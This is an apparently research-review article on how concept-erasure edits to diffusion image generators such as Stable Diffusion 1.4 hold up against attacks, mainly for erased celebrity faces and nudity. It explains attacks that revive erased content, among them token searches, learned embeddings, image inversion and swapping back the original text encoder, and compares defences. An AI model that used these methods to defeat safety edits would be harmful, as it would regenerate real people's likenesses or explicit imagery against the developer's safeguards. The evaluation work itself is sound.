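The tester gives the program 25 photographs of the person, so the embedding might carry the likeness into a model that no longer has it. An embedding of 768 numbers can't store the photographs, but it might hold a rough description of a face, since face-recognition systems often use only a few hundred numbers to tell people apart.

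Pham and colleagues used four film characters to test whether textual inversion could make Stable Diffusion 1.4 produce things it had never learned. A search of the LAION-5B dataset had found many copies of pictures of Sonic and Miles Morales, few if any of Gwen Stacy, and none of Spider-Man 2099, whose film came out after the dataset. Textual inversion reproduced Sonic and Miles Morales much better than the other two.

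The researchers also trained two small models on handwritten digits, one with all ten digits and one without any zeros. Textual inversion produced worse zeros with the second model. This comparison is cleaner because they knew exactly what data each model was trained on.

Both checks suggest that the method depends heavily on what the model has learned. But the paper shows example pictures without success rates, and neither check involves a real person. A strange costume may be harder to produce through an embedding than an unfamiliar face, since a generator already draws a wide range of plausible strangers. To find out how much of the 67% came from the photographs, a tester would have to run the same procedure on people the model had never learned.

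### Why Pham and colleagues compared erasure to a filter

In another test, the embeddings learned on the erased models also worked in the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, at least for Van Gogh's style, the example the paper shows. Users could combine the embeddings with descriptions of new scenes, much as they would ordinary words, and the resulting images had similar CLIP scores in the erased and original models.

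An embedding fitted to the erased model produced the same concept in the original model. Most likely, the embedding uses a route to the concept that existed before the edit and that the edit did not remove. If the edit had rebuilt the link between text and picture from scratch, the embedding would probably have meant something else in the original.

Han, Yang and colleagues (2024) found in *Probing Unlearned Diffusion Models* that an embedding learned on the original model was unlikely to work on an erased one. They suggest this is because the search for an embedding on the original model stops close to the person's name, where the edit has had the most effect. When they plotted embeddings that restored Barack Obama's face in models edited by four different methods, each model's embeddings formed a separate cluster.

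Han and colleagues used this explanation to attack erased models without access to them. Using only their own copy of the original model, they learned an embedding for a person, trained the copy to treat that embedding as neutral text, and searched for another. Each round moved the search further from the person's name. Some of the resulting embeddings could restore a celebrity's face in models edited by several methods, which suggests that those methods had missed some of the same ways to produce a face.

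These results fit Pham and colleagues' hypothesis that erasure had acted as a kind of input filter. The edits blocked the name and inputs close to it, and they passed developers' tests because those tests used the name and slight variations of it. UCE can have this effect without an actual filter because its edit barely changes the output for embeddings unlike the name's.

The comparison fits some methods better than others. Negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion never change the weights, so they leave the model's knowledge intact. Among methods that do change the weights, *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* found that UCE and ESD-x were highly vulnerable to learned embeddings and word searches, while some other methods resisted these attacks. Pham and colleagues' conclusion therefore applies to the first generation of methods and doesn't settle what erasure can achieve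 in principle.

### Searching for real words

Most users can enter only text, not an embedding. The text encoder's vocabulary has about 49,000 tokens, each with a fixed embedding, so the ideal embedding for a face will usually fall between them. A string of several tokens may still have nearly the same effect, because the encoder combines them, but the program has to search for it by swapping one token for another instead of adjusting an embedding in tiny steps.

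*Prompting4Debugging*, or P4D (Chin, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), keeps two versions of the prompt. The first consists of embeddings that can take any value. Before each test, the program creates the second by replacing each embedding with that of the nearest real token. It measures the error with the second version, works out which direction would reduce it, and applies the adjustment to the first. Small adjustments add up until the nearest token changes.

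P4D needs both the erased model and the original, along with a prompt that makes the original draw the person. It tries to make the two models' predictions agree by reducing

$$\lVert \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c', t)\rVert_2^2,$$

where $\theta^*$ is the original model, $c$ the ordinary prompt and $c'$ the one under construction. If the original predicts 0.8 for the person's name, the program looks for tokens that make the erased model predict 0.8 as well.

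UnlearnDiffAtk, introduced in *To Generate or Not?* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023), doesn't need the original model. It starts from a picture of the erased concept, which can come from the web, and searches for tokens that help the erased model predict the noise in it. Concept Inversion reduces the same prediction error, but UnlearnDiffAtk can only use real tokens. It treats the generator as a classifier, on the principle that the caption that best fits a picture is the one that makes the picture easiest to denoise. The attack adds three to five tokens in front of the original prompt and leaves the prompt itself unchanged.

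Both P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk are white-box searches, because they calculate how the erased model's error responds to each change. Ring-A-Bell, from Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2023), in *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?*, never runs the erased model during its search. It uses only a text encoder, such as CLIP's, and pairs of prompts that differ in the concept. Averaging the differences between their embeddings gives a direction for that concept:

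$$\hat{c} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[f(p_i^{\text{with}}) - f(p_i^{\text{without}})\right],$$

where $f$ is the encoder. The program adds a multiple of $\hat{c}$ to the embedding of a harmless prompt and looks for real tokens whose combined embedding is close to the result. It uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best strings from each round and mixes and mutates them to produce the next.

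Hsu and colleagues tested Ring-A-Bell on nudity and violence. On ESD, it raised the share of prompts that produced nudity from about 13% to 36%, or to 56% when they counted the best of three configurations. Nudity has many related words, and an edit can easily miss some of them. For one person's face, the pairs would presumably differ mainly in the name, so $\hat{c}$ would point towards exactly what the edit had changed. That would make Ring-A-Bell much weaker against an erased face.

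### Five searches on three celebrities

In August 2026, Xiang and colleagues published the most direct comparison of searches for words that bring back erased faces. They used ESD to erase Taylor Swift, Elon Musk and Adam Lambert, then selected 50 target cases for each person using pictures from the original model and a celebrity detector. A search succeeded only if the detector found a face in the new picture and ranked the right person first. The black-box searches included PEZ, which looks for words that CLIP matches to a given picture, and MMA, which looks for alternative prompts.

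| Search | Access | Taylor Swift | Elon Musk | Adam Lambert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ | Black-box | 2% | 0% | 4% |
| MMA | Black-box | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| Ring-A-Bell | Black-box | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| P4D | White-box | 98% | 100% | 90% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | White-box | 98% | 100% | 92% |

The two white-box searches succeeded in at least 90% of cases, and the three black-box searches in at most 12%. With 50 cases per person, the rates are imprecise, and even an observed rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of about 6%. But the gap between the two groups is far too large to be due to chance.

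The result also suggests that real tokens can express a face precisely enough to restore it, at least against ESD. Han and colleagues had argued that they can't, and that this makes it hard to restore a celebrity's face by searching for words. They had shown UnlearnDiffAtk falling short on Obama.

This may be partly because UnlearnDiffAtk and one version of P4D keep the original prompt. If that prompt contained the celebrity's name, the search only had to find a few extra tokens that stopped the edit from working. This would show that the edit was fragile, but it would not be indirect prompting, since the name would still be in the prompt. A filter that blocked the name would stop such a prompt before it reached the model.

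The identity table also has no results for the prompts without an attack. Zhang and colleagues count prompts that succeed without an attack towards their attack success rate, and Xiang and colleagues largely follow their protocol. ESD usually blocks a bare name, but its ESD-x version was less reliable for Musk when the prompt also named another celebrity. Some of the prompts behind the 100% for Musk could therefore have succeeded without any search.

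It is also unclear how much the optimisation itself adds. On nudity, Zhang and colleagues found that ESD failed on 20% of the original prompts and on 76% after UnlearnDiffAtk modified them. With random text instead, and as many tries as the search had steps, ESD failed on 58%. Randomly disturbing the prompt was enough to undo much of the erasure without knowledge of the weights. None of these studies reports the same comparison for faces, where random text may do much worse.

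The white-box success rates for words aren't directly comparable with the 61% that Concept Inversion achieved on ESD. UnlearnDiffAtk runs a new search for each prompt, usually with the latent seed fixed, and tailors its tokens to one target picture. Concept Inversion learns a single embedding that has to work across hundreds of pictures with different seeds. A high rate for UnlearnDiffAtk therefore means that nearly every target had some string of tokens that worked, while Concept Inversion's rate measures how often the same embedding works.

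### What a person typing prompts can do

Someone who only types into a website can't run the white-box searches, because they can't see how the model's error changes with each token. These searches also take a lot of computing. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, UnlearnDiffAtk needed roughly 25 to 40 minutes per prompt on a professional graphics card. The black-box rates better reflect this user's position, and they suggest that even a simple erasure can block most automated searches that have no access to the model's internals.

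But such a user could exceed 12%. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (2026) describes black-box attacks as searches with query-only access to the model. A person with that access can adjust the prompt after seeing each picture, whereas Ring-A-Bell prepares its words without that feedback. Ordinary language can also work better than a search program, as Fuchi and Takagi's descriptions of Donald Trump did against ESD. A program that compares embeddings may keep choosing prompts whose embeddings are close to that of the name, which a description can avoid.

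A user can also copy a prompt that someone else found with full access to another model. Chin and colleagues tried nudity prompts that had worked on all four restricted Stable Diffusion models in their study on three other generators. The prompts succeeded 56% of the time on SDXL, 31% on Midjourney and 9% on DALL·E 3. These versions are old, and the test didn't involve faces. A string tailored to one person, one edit and one seed might transfer less well, and a service that recognises faces in its output could still catch the picture.

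Someone who runs the model at home could learn an embedding for an erased person and share it with other users of the same edited model, since it is only a short list of numbers. But they would hardly need to with a model as widely copied as Stable Diffusion 1.4, because they could use the original weights instead.

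## Do erasure methods built to resist attack hold up?

Text-side attacks bring back erased faces by finding inputs the erasure did not cover. A developer can run the same kind of search before releasing a model and erase whatever it finds. Several methods published since 2024 do this, while others retrain the text encoder so that a person's name no longer gets a distinctive embedding. The best of these methods hold up far better than ESD or UCE against the standard text-side attacks, including on faces. It is less clear how well they would resist an attack designed for them.

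### Attacking the model during training

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, adapted adversarial training, a standard way of making image classifiers harder to fool. Several of them had also worked on UnlearnDiffAtk. Their method, AdvUnlearn, alternates between attacking the model and retraining it. The attack keeps the model's weights fixed and searches for an embedding that makes the model produce the erased concept again when placed before the prompt. The retraining then erases the concept from that altered prompt, using ESD's target. The old embedding may not work on the new weights, so each round starts with a new search. The main experiments used 1,000 rounds, with 30 search steps in each.

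Each round of training reduces

$$\ell_{\text{ESD}}(\theta, c^*) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\left[\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, r, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, r, t)\rVert_2^2\right],$$

where $c^*$ is the attack prompt from that round, $r$ is a harmless prompt and $\theta^*$ is the frozen original. The second term penalises the model for changing its predictions on a set of 243 ordinary prompts, each asking for a photo of some kind of object.

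The results for nudity show why that term is there. The attack is UnlearnDiffAtk, and a lower FID means better ordinary pictures.

| Method | Part of the model it trains | Attack success rate | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | None | 100% | 16.7 |
| ESD | Denoiser | 73.2% | 18.2 |
| ESD with adversarial training | Denoiser | 43.5% | 26.5 |
| AdvUnlearn | Denoiser | 64.8% | 19.9 |
| ESD | Text encoder | 3.5% | 59.1 |
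| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 21.1% | 19.3 |

Adversarial training alone made the attack less successful but degraded images from ordinary prompts. Adding protection for ordinary prompts repaired most of that damage but reversed most of the reduction in attack success. Applying adversarial training to the text encoder instead worked much better, but only with that protection. Plain ESD on the text encoder nearly stopped the attack but severely degraded image quality, with an FID of 59.

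AdvUnlearn was much weaker against Concept Inversion, which searches for a new embedding, than against UnlearnDiffAtk. Across nudity, Van Gogh's style and four kinds of object, Concept Inversion succeeded in 24% to 48% of cases and UnlearnDiffAtk in 2% to 21%. Some of Concept Inversion's successes may be weak evidence that the erasure failed because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a learned embedding can represent things a model never saw in training.

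Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues (2024), in *STEREO*, blamed this weakness on "blind spots" left by adversarial training. Their method searches for ways to revive the concept before the final erasure. In this first stage, it erases the concept, uses textual inversion to learn an embedding that revives it, erases that embedding too, and repeats the process for several rounds. Erasing a list of synonyms was not enough, because Concept Inversion could still recover the erased concept "church".

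By the end of this stage, the model resists attack but draws everything else badly, so STEREO discards it and keeps only the embeddings. The second stage returns to the original weights and erases the concept once. The training target moves the prediction away from the embeddings found earlier and towards a harmless anchor concept, to limit the damage to other concepts. If the unprompted prediction is 0.2, the anchor's is 0.3 and a reviving embedding's is 0.8, a simplified target with equal weights is $0.2 + (0.3 - 0.2) - (0.8 - 0.2) = -0.3$.

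A third method, RECE, repeats a calculation like UCE's each time it finds an embedding that revives the erased concept. It is fast but doesn't seem to search widely enough. In Xiang and colleagues' tests on nudity, UnlearnDiffAtk still succeeded 63% of the time against RECE, compared with 79% against UCE.

### Changing what a name means to the model

TEA, the method of Farashah and colleagues, trains only the text encoder and doesn't search for attacks. For each celebrity, a language model writes ten prompts that name the person and, for each of these, five similar prompts that don't. A small second network, the discriminator, learns to classify which kind of prompt produced the encoder's output, while the encoder learns to make it misclassify. If the encoder succeeds, the denoiser receives much the same information whether or not the prompt contains the name. A further loss term keeps the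 embeddings of prompts that don't name the person close to what they were before training.

TEA aligns every token, not just the name, because in "Albert Einstein walking in the street" the embeddings of "walking" and "street" also contain some information about Einstein. In a test on nudity, a black-box attack called MMA succeeded 28.3% of the time when only the words expressing the concept were aligned, compared with 1.2% when TEA aligned every token.

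Farashah and colleagues also proved a bound on how often the person can appear:

$$R_{\text{name}} \le R_{\text{neutral}} + \tfrac{1}{2}d.$$

The two $R$ terms are the rates at which prompts with and without the name produce the person. The quantity $\tfrac{1}{2}d$ is the largest difference in how often any classifier, from a sufficiently broad class, flags the two groups of embeddings. If prompts without the name produce the person 1% of the time and $\tfrac{1}{2}d$ is 0.03, prompts with the name do so at most 4% of the time. The bound covers only prompts drawn from the same distribution as those used to calculate it. An optimised string of tokens may be nothing like them, so the method still needs to be tested against attacks.

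TEA takes about five seconds to train, compared with about 15 hours for AdvUnlearn. That difference would matter to a developer handling frequent removal requests.

### Erased celebrities under attack

Xiang and colleagues ran their five searches for words on both ESD and STEREO, using the same 50 target cases each for Taylor Swift, Elon Musk and Adam Lambert. The two white-box searches succeeded at least 90% of the time against ESD, but all five searches failed in all 150 cases against STEREO. If the three people are equally hard to recover, the true success rate of any one search against STEREO is probably below about 2%.

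STEREO did less well on nudity, where P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk each still succeeded about 25% of the time, and on churches, where P4D succeeded 8% of the time and UnlearnDiffAtk 10%. It may be easier to stop text prompts from producing a single face than a broad category that people can describe in many ways. But the identity table covers only three people, and it leaves out Concept Inversion, which Xiang and colleagues tried on STEREO only for a style, nudity and a fish.

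Farashah and colleagues erased ten celebrities, including Angelina Jolie, Anne Hathaway and Andrew Garfield, from one model and tested it with two attacks. They ran UnlearnDiffAtk on 50 images, then used Ring-A-Bell to write 50 prompts and tried each prompt with five latent seeds.

| Method | Part of the model it changes | Success of Ring-A-Bell | Success of UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEA | Text encoder | 0.8% | 4.0% |
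| DES | Text encoder | 1.2% | 6.0% |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 0.0% | 6.0% |
| GLoCE | Denoiser | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| UCE | Denoiser | 8.4% | 76.0% |
| ESD | Denoiser | 16.0% | 92.0% |

The three methods that change the text encoder did far better than the rest. Their order under UnlearnDiffAtk isn't meaningful, because 4% and 6% differ by only one image out of 50. With two successful attacks in 50, TEA's true rate could be from about 0.5% to 14%.

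On ordinary prompts that named the ten people, GLoCE left only 5.2% of pictures recognisable and hardly affected pictures of anyone else, which gave it a slightly better overall score than TEA. Under UnlearnDiffAtk, that share rose to 38%. GLoCE adds a small module to the denoiser for each erased person, with a gate that opens only when the developing picture has features like those the person's name normally produces. This selectivity protects other people's faces, but it may also make GLoCE vulnerable, since an optimised prompt can perhaps produce the erased face through features that don't open the gate.

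### The cost to everyone else

To resist attack, a method has to cover a whole region of inputs around a person's name, and that region can include other people. *AEGIS* (2026) describes this trade-off in existing methods as one between robustness and retention of other concepts. In *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026), several methods that erased garbage trucks also left the model unable to draw a tow truck.

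The same thing happens with faces. Farashah and colleagues asked each edited model for 2,500 pictures of 100 celebrities it was supposed to keep. The celebrity detector recognised the right person in 89.8% of pictures from the original model, 89.7% after TEA had erased one person, and 82.6% after it had erased ten. AdvUnlearn and DES preserved fewer of these celebrities than TEA did, whether they erased one, five or ten people. AdvUnlearn may do worse because its protected prompts, as originally designed, ask for photos of objects, so nothing in its training directly protects other celebrities' faces. When AdvUnlearn erased only one person, 29% of its pictures of that person had no detectable face, which inflates its erasure score.

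Xiang and colleagues' identity table reports only attacks, so we don't know whether the STEREO model that scored 0% could still draw other celebrities. *SuMa* (2025) found that STEREO's resistance to Concept Inversion came with poorer image quality. A model that draws faces badly will also tend to defeat attacks, because the detector won't recognise anyone.

In *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026) attribute the damage to what faces have in common. An earlier method, AdaVD, edits the value vectors that cross-attention passes to the picture. It records the vector $t$ that the name produces and subtracts the part that points along $t$ from every similar vector. But $t$ contains both what makes the picture a face and what makes it this particular face, so the subtraction removes some of both.

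Their method, CARE, keeps the subtraction and changes its direction. The developer chooses a few concepts to keep, six by default, and stacks their value vectors as the rows of a matrix $B$. The new direction is

$$d = \left(\frac{1}{M}B^\top B + \gamma I\right)^{-1} t,$$

where $M$ is the number of kept concepts and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the method protects them. The inverse shrinks the parts of $t$ that the kept concepts share.

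In a made-up example, each vector has two numbers. The first represents general face structure, and the second represents what is unique to the erased person, whose vector is $t = (0.8, 0.6)$. If the kept concepts vary only in the first number, so that the matrix in brackets has 1.0 and 0.2 on its diagonal, then $d = (0.8, 3.0)$, which points mostly towards the unique part. With its gate fully open, AdaVD would turn another person's vector, $(0.8, 0)$, into about $(0.29, -0.38)$ and destroy most of the face structure. CARE would leave about $(0.75, -0.20)$. CARE turns the erased person's vector into $(0.60, -0.16)$, so the model still draws a face but without the feature that identified the person.

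The next table shows how much pictures of four other people changed after each method erased Bruce Lee, measured by FID.

| Method | Marilyn Monroe | Melania Trump | Anne Hathaway | Tom Cruise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACE | 74.8 | 68.8 | 75.1 | 71.2 |
| SPM | 26.9 | 7.8 | 9.5 | 28.5 |
| AdaVD | 6.7 | 5.1 | 6.4 | 13.1 |
| CARE | 3.3 | 4.4 | 5.1 | 5.9 |

CARE also erased Lee more thoroughly than the other three, at least by CLIP score, which measures how well the pictures match his name. A high FID doesn't necessarily mean someone has become unrecognisable, though. When MACE erased Marilyn Monroe, Cruise's FID was 73, but his pictures matched his name as well as before the edit. Many of them may still have shown Cruise, but with a different pose, clothes or background.

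Melania Trump was harder to separate from the others. CARE erased her less completely than MACE did, and it changed pictures of Hathaway slightly more than AdaVD did. Lee was also erased less completely when Upman and colleagues chose concepts to keep that were closely related to him. His CLIP score after erasure was 22.9 instead of 17.2, because the method protected part of what identified him. The more similarly the model represents two people, the harder it is to erase one without leaving traces or harming pictures of the other.

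Gong and colleagues approach the same problem in GRACE by subtracting the name's component from the prompt's CLIP embedding and training the picture to match what remains. Like GLoCE, CARE and GRACE use gates. CARE's gate opens only when a value vector resembles the one the name produces, so an embedding unlike the name might not open it. Upman and colleagues' comparisons use ordinary prompts, and GLoCE's record suggests that a method can do well on those and still have a serious weakness.

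### Testing against attacks the defender knew

A low attack success rate is stronger evidence of robustness when the attack differs from those the defender trained against. STEREO uses textual inversion to find the embeddings it trains against, and Concept Inversion uses the same technique, so STEREO's resistance to that attack is unsurprising. *BARRIER* (2026), which introduces an erasure method without adversarial training, makes this point about STEREO and AdvUnlearn. Without preparing for either attack, the new method held UnlearnDiffAtk to a 38% success rate on nudity and Concept Inversion to 14%. STEREO resisted both attacks better than the new method did, but AdvUnlearn did so only for UnlearnDiffAtk.

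STEREO's zeros on faces are stronger evidence than this might suggest, because the five searches look for real words and STEREO trains on embeddings. Every word in the vocabulary has an embedding, so a defence that covers embeddings widely should also cover many words. P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk also had full access to the hardened version, so they were not just replaying old prompts. However, the kind of input the searches could try and how long they ran stayed fixed.

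Those settings can matter a lot. The table compares results for nudity from four studies, including *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025). A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Defence | Study | UnlearnDiffAtk | Concept Inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvUnlearn | Zhang and colleagues | 21.1% | 39.4% |
| AdvUnlearn | *BARRIER* | 3.4% | 66.3% |
| AdvUnlearn | Xiang and colleagues | 23.2% | – |
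| STEREO | *BARRIER* | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| STEREO | Xiang and colleagues | 25.4% | 16.9% |
| STEREO | *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* | 31.0% | – |

The same attack on the same defence succeeded 4% of the time in one study and 31% in another. The studies probably differ in their prompts, detectors and search settings. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* also found a case where STEREO blocked UnlearnDiffAtk and Concept Inversion but not Ring-A-Bell, which is usually a weaker attack. The identity results for STEREO and TEA each come from a single study, so another team could well get different numbers.

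A better test would let the attacker adapt to the defence. *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (2026) does something like this in ordinary language. An agent proposes ways an erased model might fail, tests them and revises them. At least one failure was exposed by 34% of its ideas against MACE and 68% against SPM. The agent usually found a successful idea within two rounds, and failed to find one only for Superman on MACE. Training ESD for longer cut the share of successful ideas from 69% to 39%, so stronger erasure helped. Running the same test on STEREO or TEA with erased celebrities would be more informative about those defences than another run of Ring-A-Bell.

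For someone with white-box access, the best-adapted attack on TEA is to put the original text encoder back, which requires no search. TEA leaves the denoiser unchanged, so this restores the original model, and the encoder that Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses is public. The same swap undoes AdvUnlearn when it trains the text encoder. Zhang and colleagues present the ease of swapping as an advantage, since their hardened encoder also cut UnlearnDiffAtk's success on Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 96% to 16%, but a user can remove it just as easily. Farashah and colleagues exclude attackers who change the weights. STEREO edits the denoiser, so a new encoder wouldn't undo it. Image inversion, which uses no text, still recovered all three celebrities STEREO had erased, and *VisualErase* (2026) tries to block that attack.

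A hardened encoder makes more sense on a company's own servers, where users cannot replace it or run UnlearnDiffAtk. The closest figures for how often such users would succeed are the Ring-A-Bell success rates, which are about 1% or less for AdvUnlearn, DES and TEA. A person who adjusts each prompt after seeing the last picture might succeed more often.

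## Does recovering a face prove the model still knew it?

Xiang and colleagues tested STEREO on Taylor Swift, Elon Musk and Adam Lambert. STEREO blocked all their searches for words that would produce the faces, but image inversion recovered all three. The researchers see this as evidence that STEREO had cut the link between name and face but left the face in the model. However, image inversion starts from a picture of the person, so the recovered face may have come from that picture rather than from what the model still knew.

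AdvUnlearn and TEA can leave the denoiser unchanged, so whatever it had learned about a face must still be there. The evidence is nearly as clear for ESD, because adding a few words restored all three faces at least 90% of the time. It is less clear for STEREO, because STEREO changes the denoiser and word searches fail on it. *VisualErase* reports that Concept Inversion, which learns an embedding from photographs, recovered Swift 76% of the time from ESD but failed on STEREO. The only test that recovered her face from STEREO was the one that supplies the most information about it.

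### How much the tester supplies

| Test | What the tester gives the model |
|---|---|
| Added noise | The erased name and extra random noise |
| Search for words | A few tokens, sometimes alongside the original prompt |
| Concept Inversion | One embedding of 768 numbers, reused for every picture |
| Completion | A picture that the original model has begun |
| Inpainting | A picture with one part missing |
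| Image inversion | A separate latent seed of 16,384 numbers for each picture |

In Stable Diffusion 1.4, a latent is four 64-by-64 grids, or 16,384 numbers in total. A latent seed is the same size as a compressed picture, so it can hold everything in one. The embedding has about a twentieth as many numbers and has to work with many different seeds. Even so, Pham and colleagues' checks couldn't rule out that the embedding carries some of a real person's likeness into the model.

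Image inversion is also an odd attack, since anyone who uses it to reproduce a picture of Swift must already have that picture. It is mainly useful for testing what an erased model can still generate.

### Running the generator backwards

Some sampling procedures, including one called DDIM, add no new randomness after the seed. The same model, prompt and seed then always give the same picture. Image inversion starts from the picture and works back to a seed, one step at a time, using

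$$z_t = C_1 z_{t-1} + C_2\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c).$$

Here $z_{t-1}$ is the cleaner latent, $z_t$ is the noisier one the program has to find, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are known constants for that step. Because $z_t$ appears on both sides, calculating it requires the model's noise prediction for a latent the program doesn't have yet.

Standard inversion uses the prediction for $z_{t-1}$ instead. Suppose $C_1 = 0.98$, $C_2 = 0.03$, one number in the cleaner latent is 1, and the model predicts noise of 0.5 there. The program sets the noisier value to $0.98 + 0.015 = 0.995$. If the model predicts 0.7 from that noisier value, generation returns 0.994 instead of 1. This small error can build up over 50 steps until generation no longer reproduces the picture properly.

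### Are the seeds plausible?

A seed that reproduces a picture might be so unusual that the generator would never start from it in normal use. Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues tried to rule this out in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024). They studied nine erasure methods and six concepts (nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and the tench), none of which was a person.

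They argued that once a concept has been erased from a model, no likely seed should produce a good picture of it. Churches, for example, have in effect been erased if the model can draw one only from a very unlikely seed, but not if an ordinary-looking seed works.

Generators normally draw each number in the seed from a standard normal distribution, which makes the likelihood easy to calculate. The researchers used its negative logarithm,

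$$\text{NLL}(z) = \frac{k}{2}\log(2\pi) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_i^2,$$

where $k$ is 16,384. Lower values mean more likely seeds, and a typical random seed scores about 23,300. They inverted pictures of the erased concept and a reference set of everyday photographs, then measured how far each group's scores were from those of random seeds. Dividing the first distance by the second gives a relative distance. A value near 1 means that seeds for the erased concept are about as plausible as seeds for everyday photographs. To illustrate successful forgetting, they drew an example with a value of 43.

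The highest value was about 2.4 or 2.5 (the text and the table differ slightly), for parachutes after ESD, but the unedited model already scored 2.17 on them. The reconstructions also hardly differed. On a standard measure of how closely a copy matches the original, where higher is better, churches scored between 28.7 and 28.8 decibels after every erasure and 28.7 with no erasure.

They also found that one picture can have many seeds. Starting the search from ten unrelated photographs gave ten well-separated seeds that all reproduced roughly the same picture. They concluded that erasing a concept completely may be intractable, because a developer would have to block so many seeds.

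Erased and unedited models may score almost the same because erasure removed almost no visual information, as Rusanovsky and colleagues believe, or because inversion can reproduce almost any picture with any competent denoiser, regardless of what was erased. Both explanations also fit the many seeds.

The likelihood score doesn't settle whether the model still knew the face, because it depends only on the sum of the squares of the numbers in the seed. Pure noise and a seed with a picture hidden in it get the same score if they have the same overall size. The most likely seed by this measure is a row of zeros, which the researchers found makes a poor picture, so they compared groups of seeds instead of relying on the raw score.

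The researchers themselves raised the possibility that inversion is too powerful. They cut a picture of a church into small patches, shuffled them, inverted the result and put the reconstructed patches back in order. A classifier no longer detected a church, but the picture's CLIP similarity to the word "church" fell by only 10%. The shuffled picture had a less likely seed and a much worse reconstruction, which they took as a sign that the analysis still worked. But this seems to show that the method favours natural-looking pictures, which would include a photograph of a complete stranger.

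Part of the disagreement is about what "memory" means. Rusanovsky and colleagues count a model as remembering an image if it can generate it, whether through training on that image or through general ability. By that definition, a model could remember someone who never appeared in its training data. This is reasonable for studying what a model can be made to draw, but a developer can't use it to determine whether an erasure removed anything about a particular person.

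Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *M-ErasureBench*, found a similar pattern with ten everyday categories, such as airplanes and cats. They tested ESD, UCE and Receler, which uses adversarial training. Prompts naming the erased object produced it in 15% to 27% of pictures, while inverted seeds with an empty prompt produced it in 93% to 95%. They nearly concede that the tester supplies some of the answer when they note that an inverted latent "inherently preserves concept-related information".

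Their proposed defence supports the same conclusion. Early in generation, it finds the part of the latent where the object is forming and replaces that part with fresh noise. This cut the rate from 93% to 35% for ESD and from 95% to 54% for UCE, so much of the apparent recovery depended on what was in that part of the latent. But an unedited model with no prompt might also have filled the gap with something else, so this is only weak evidence that the erased models had lost the object.

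### Three celebrities recovered from STEREO

In March 2026, Xiang and colleagues introduced TINA, an inversion attack that uses no text. Inverting with the erased concept's name in the prompt fails because the edited model resists it. An empty prompt avoids that resistance, but the step-by-step errors get worse without text to guide the predictions.

TINA corrects those errors by starting each step from the standard estimate of $z_t$ and adjusting it 25 times to reduce the difference between the two sides of the inversion equation. In the example above, it would look for a value from which the model's prediction leads back to 1. The paper called a successful reconstruction "definitive proof" that the visual knowledge had survived.

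TINA+, published that August, adds safeguards against false recoveries and extends the tests to celebrities. Xiang and colleagues used the same 50 cases per person as in their word searches and took the target pictures from the original model. They inverted each picture with the erased model, generated a new picture from the resulting seed and ran the celebrity detector on it.

| Erasure | Taylor Swift | Elon Musk | Adam Lambert |
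|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 96% | 98% | 94% |
| STEREO | 94% | 46% | 64% |

TINA+ also far outperformed learned embeddings on other concepts STEREO had erased. It recovered Van Gogh's style in 46% of cases and the tench in 66%, compared with 4% and 2% for Concept Inversion. TINA+ also worked on PixArt, a generator that uses a transformer instead of the older denoiser design. After the researchers used ESD to erase parachutes from PixArt, TINA+ recovered them in 42 of 50 cases.

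### The same test on a network that had learned nothing

The paper's most important experiment is its negative control, which replaced the trained denoiser with one whose weights were random. This denoiser had not been trained on any images, so any recognisable image of Swift it produced had to come from the test itself. The figures below show how often the detector or style classifier reported a success.

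| Inversion method | Taylor Swift | Van Gogh's style |
|---|---|---|
| Standard inversion | 86% | 48% |
| TINA | 88% | 60% |
| TINA with a noisier start | 60% | 28% |
| TINA+ | 0% | 0% |

In 88% of cases, TINA "recovered" Swift from a network that had learned nothing. A high success rate for TINA therefore can't prove that an erased model kept anything, contrary to the claim in the March paper. The same doubt applies to other work that relies on inversion without such a control.

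A random network can return a face, apparently because the seed still contains a copy of the picture. Suppose the network always predicted zero noise. The inversion equation would become $z_t = C_1 z_{t-1}$, and because $C_1$ is slightly below 1, each step would slightly shrink the values in the compressed picture. The final "seed" would be a faint copy of the picture. Generation would reverse the steps and restore the original values, and the decoder, which was still trained, would turn them into a photograph of Swift. A random network's predictions aren't exactly zero, but something similar seems to happen.

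TINA+ tries to exclude such seeds by checking the latent's "energy", the sum of its squared numbers. When a program adds real noise to a picture, the expected energy at step $t$ is

$$m_t = \bar{\alpha}_t \lVert z_0 \rVert^2 + (1 - \bar{\alpha}_t) D,$$

where $z_0$ is the compressed picture, $D$ is 16,384, and $\bar{\alpha}_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as noise replaces the picture. The variance is

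$$v_t = 2(1-\bar{\alpha}_t)^2 D + 4\bar{\alpha}_t(1-\bar{\alpha}_t)\lVert z_0 \rVert^2.$$

The method works out how many standard deviations the latent's energy is from $m_t$ and penalises it if it falls more than ten below.

For a picture with an energy of 12,000, the expected energy at the point where $\bar{\alpha}_t = 0.5$ is $6{,}000 + 8{,}192 = 14{,}192$, with a standard deviation of about 142. The penalty starts below roughly 12,770. A faint copy of the picture with no noise would have an energy of only 6,000, about 58 standard deviations below the expected value, so the penalty would push the search away from it.

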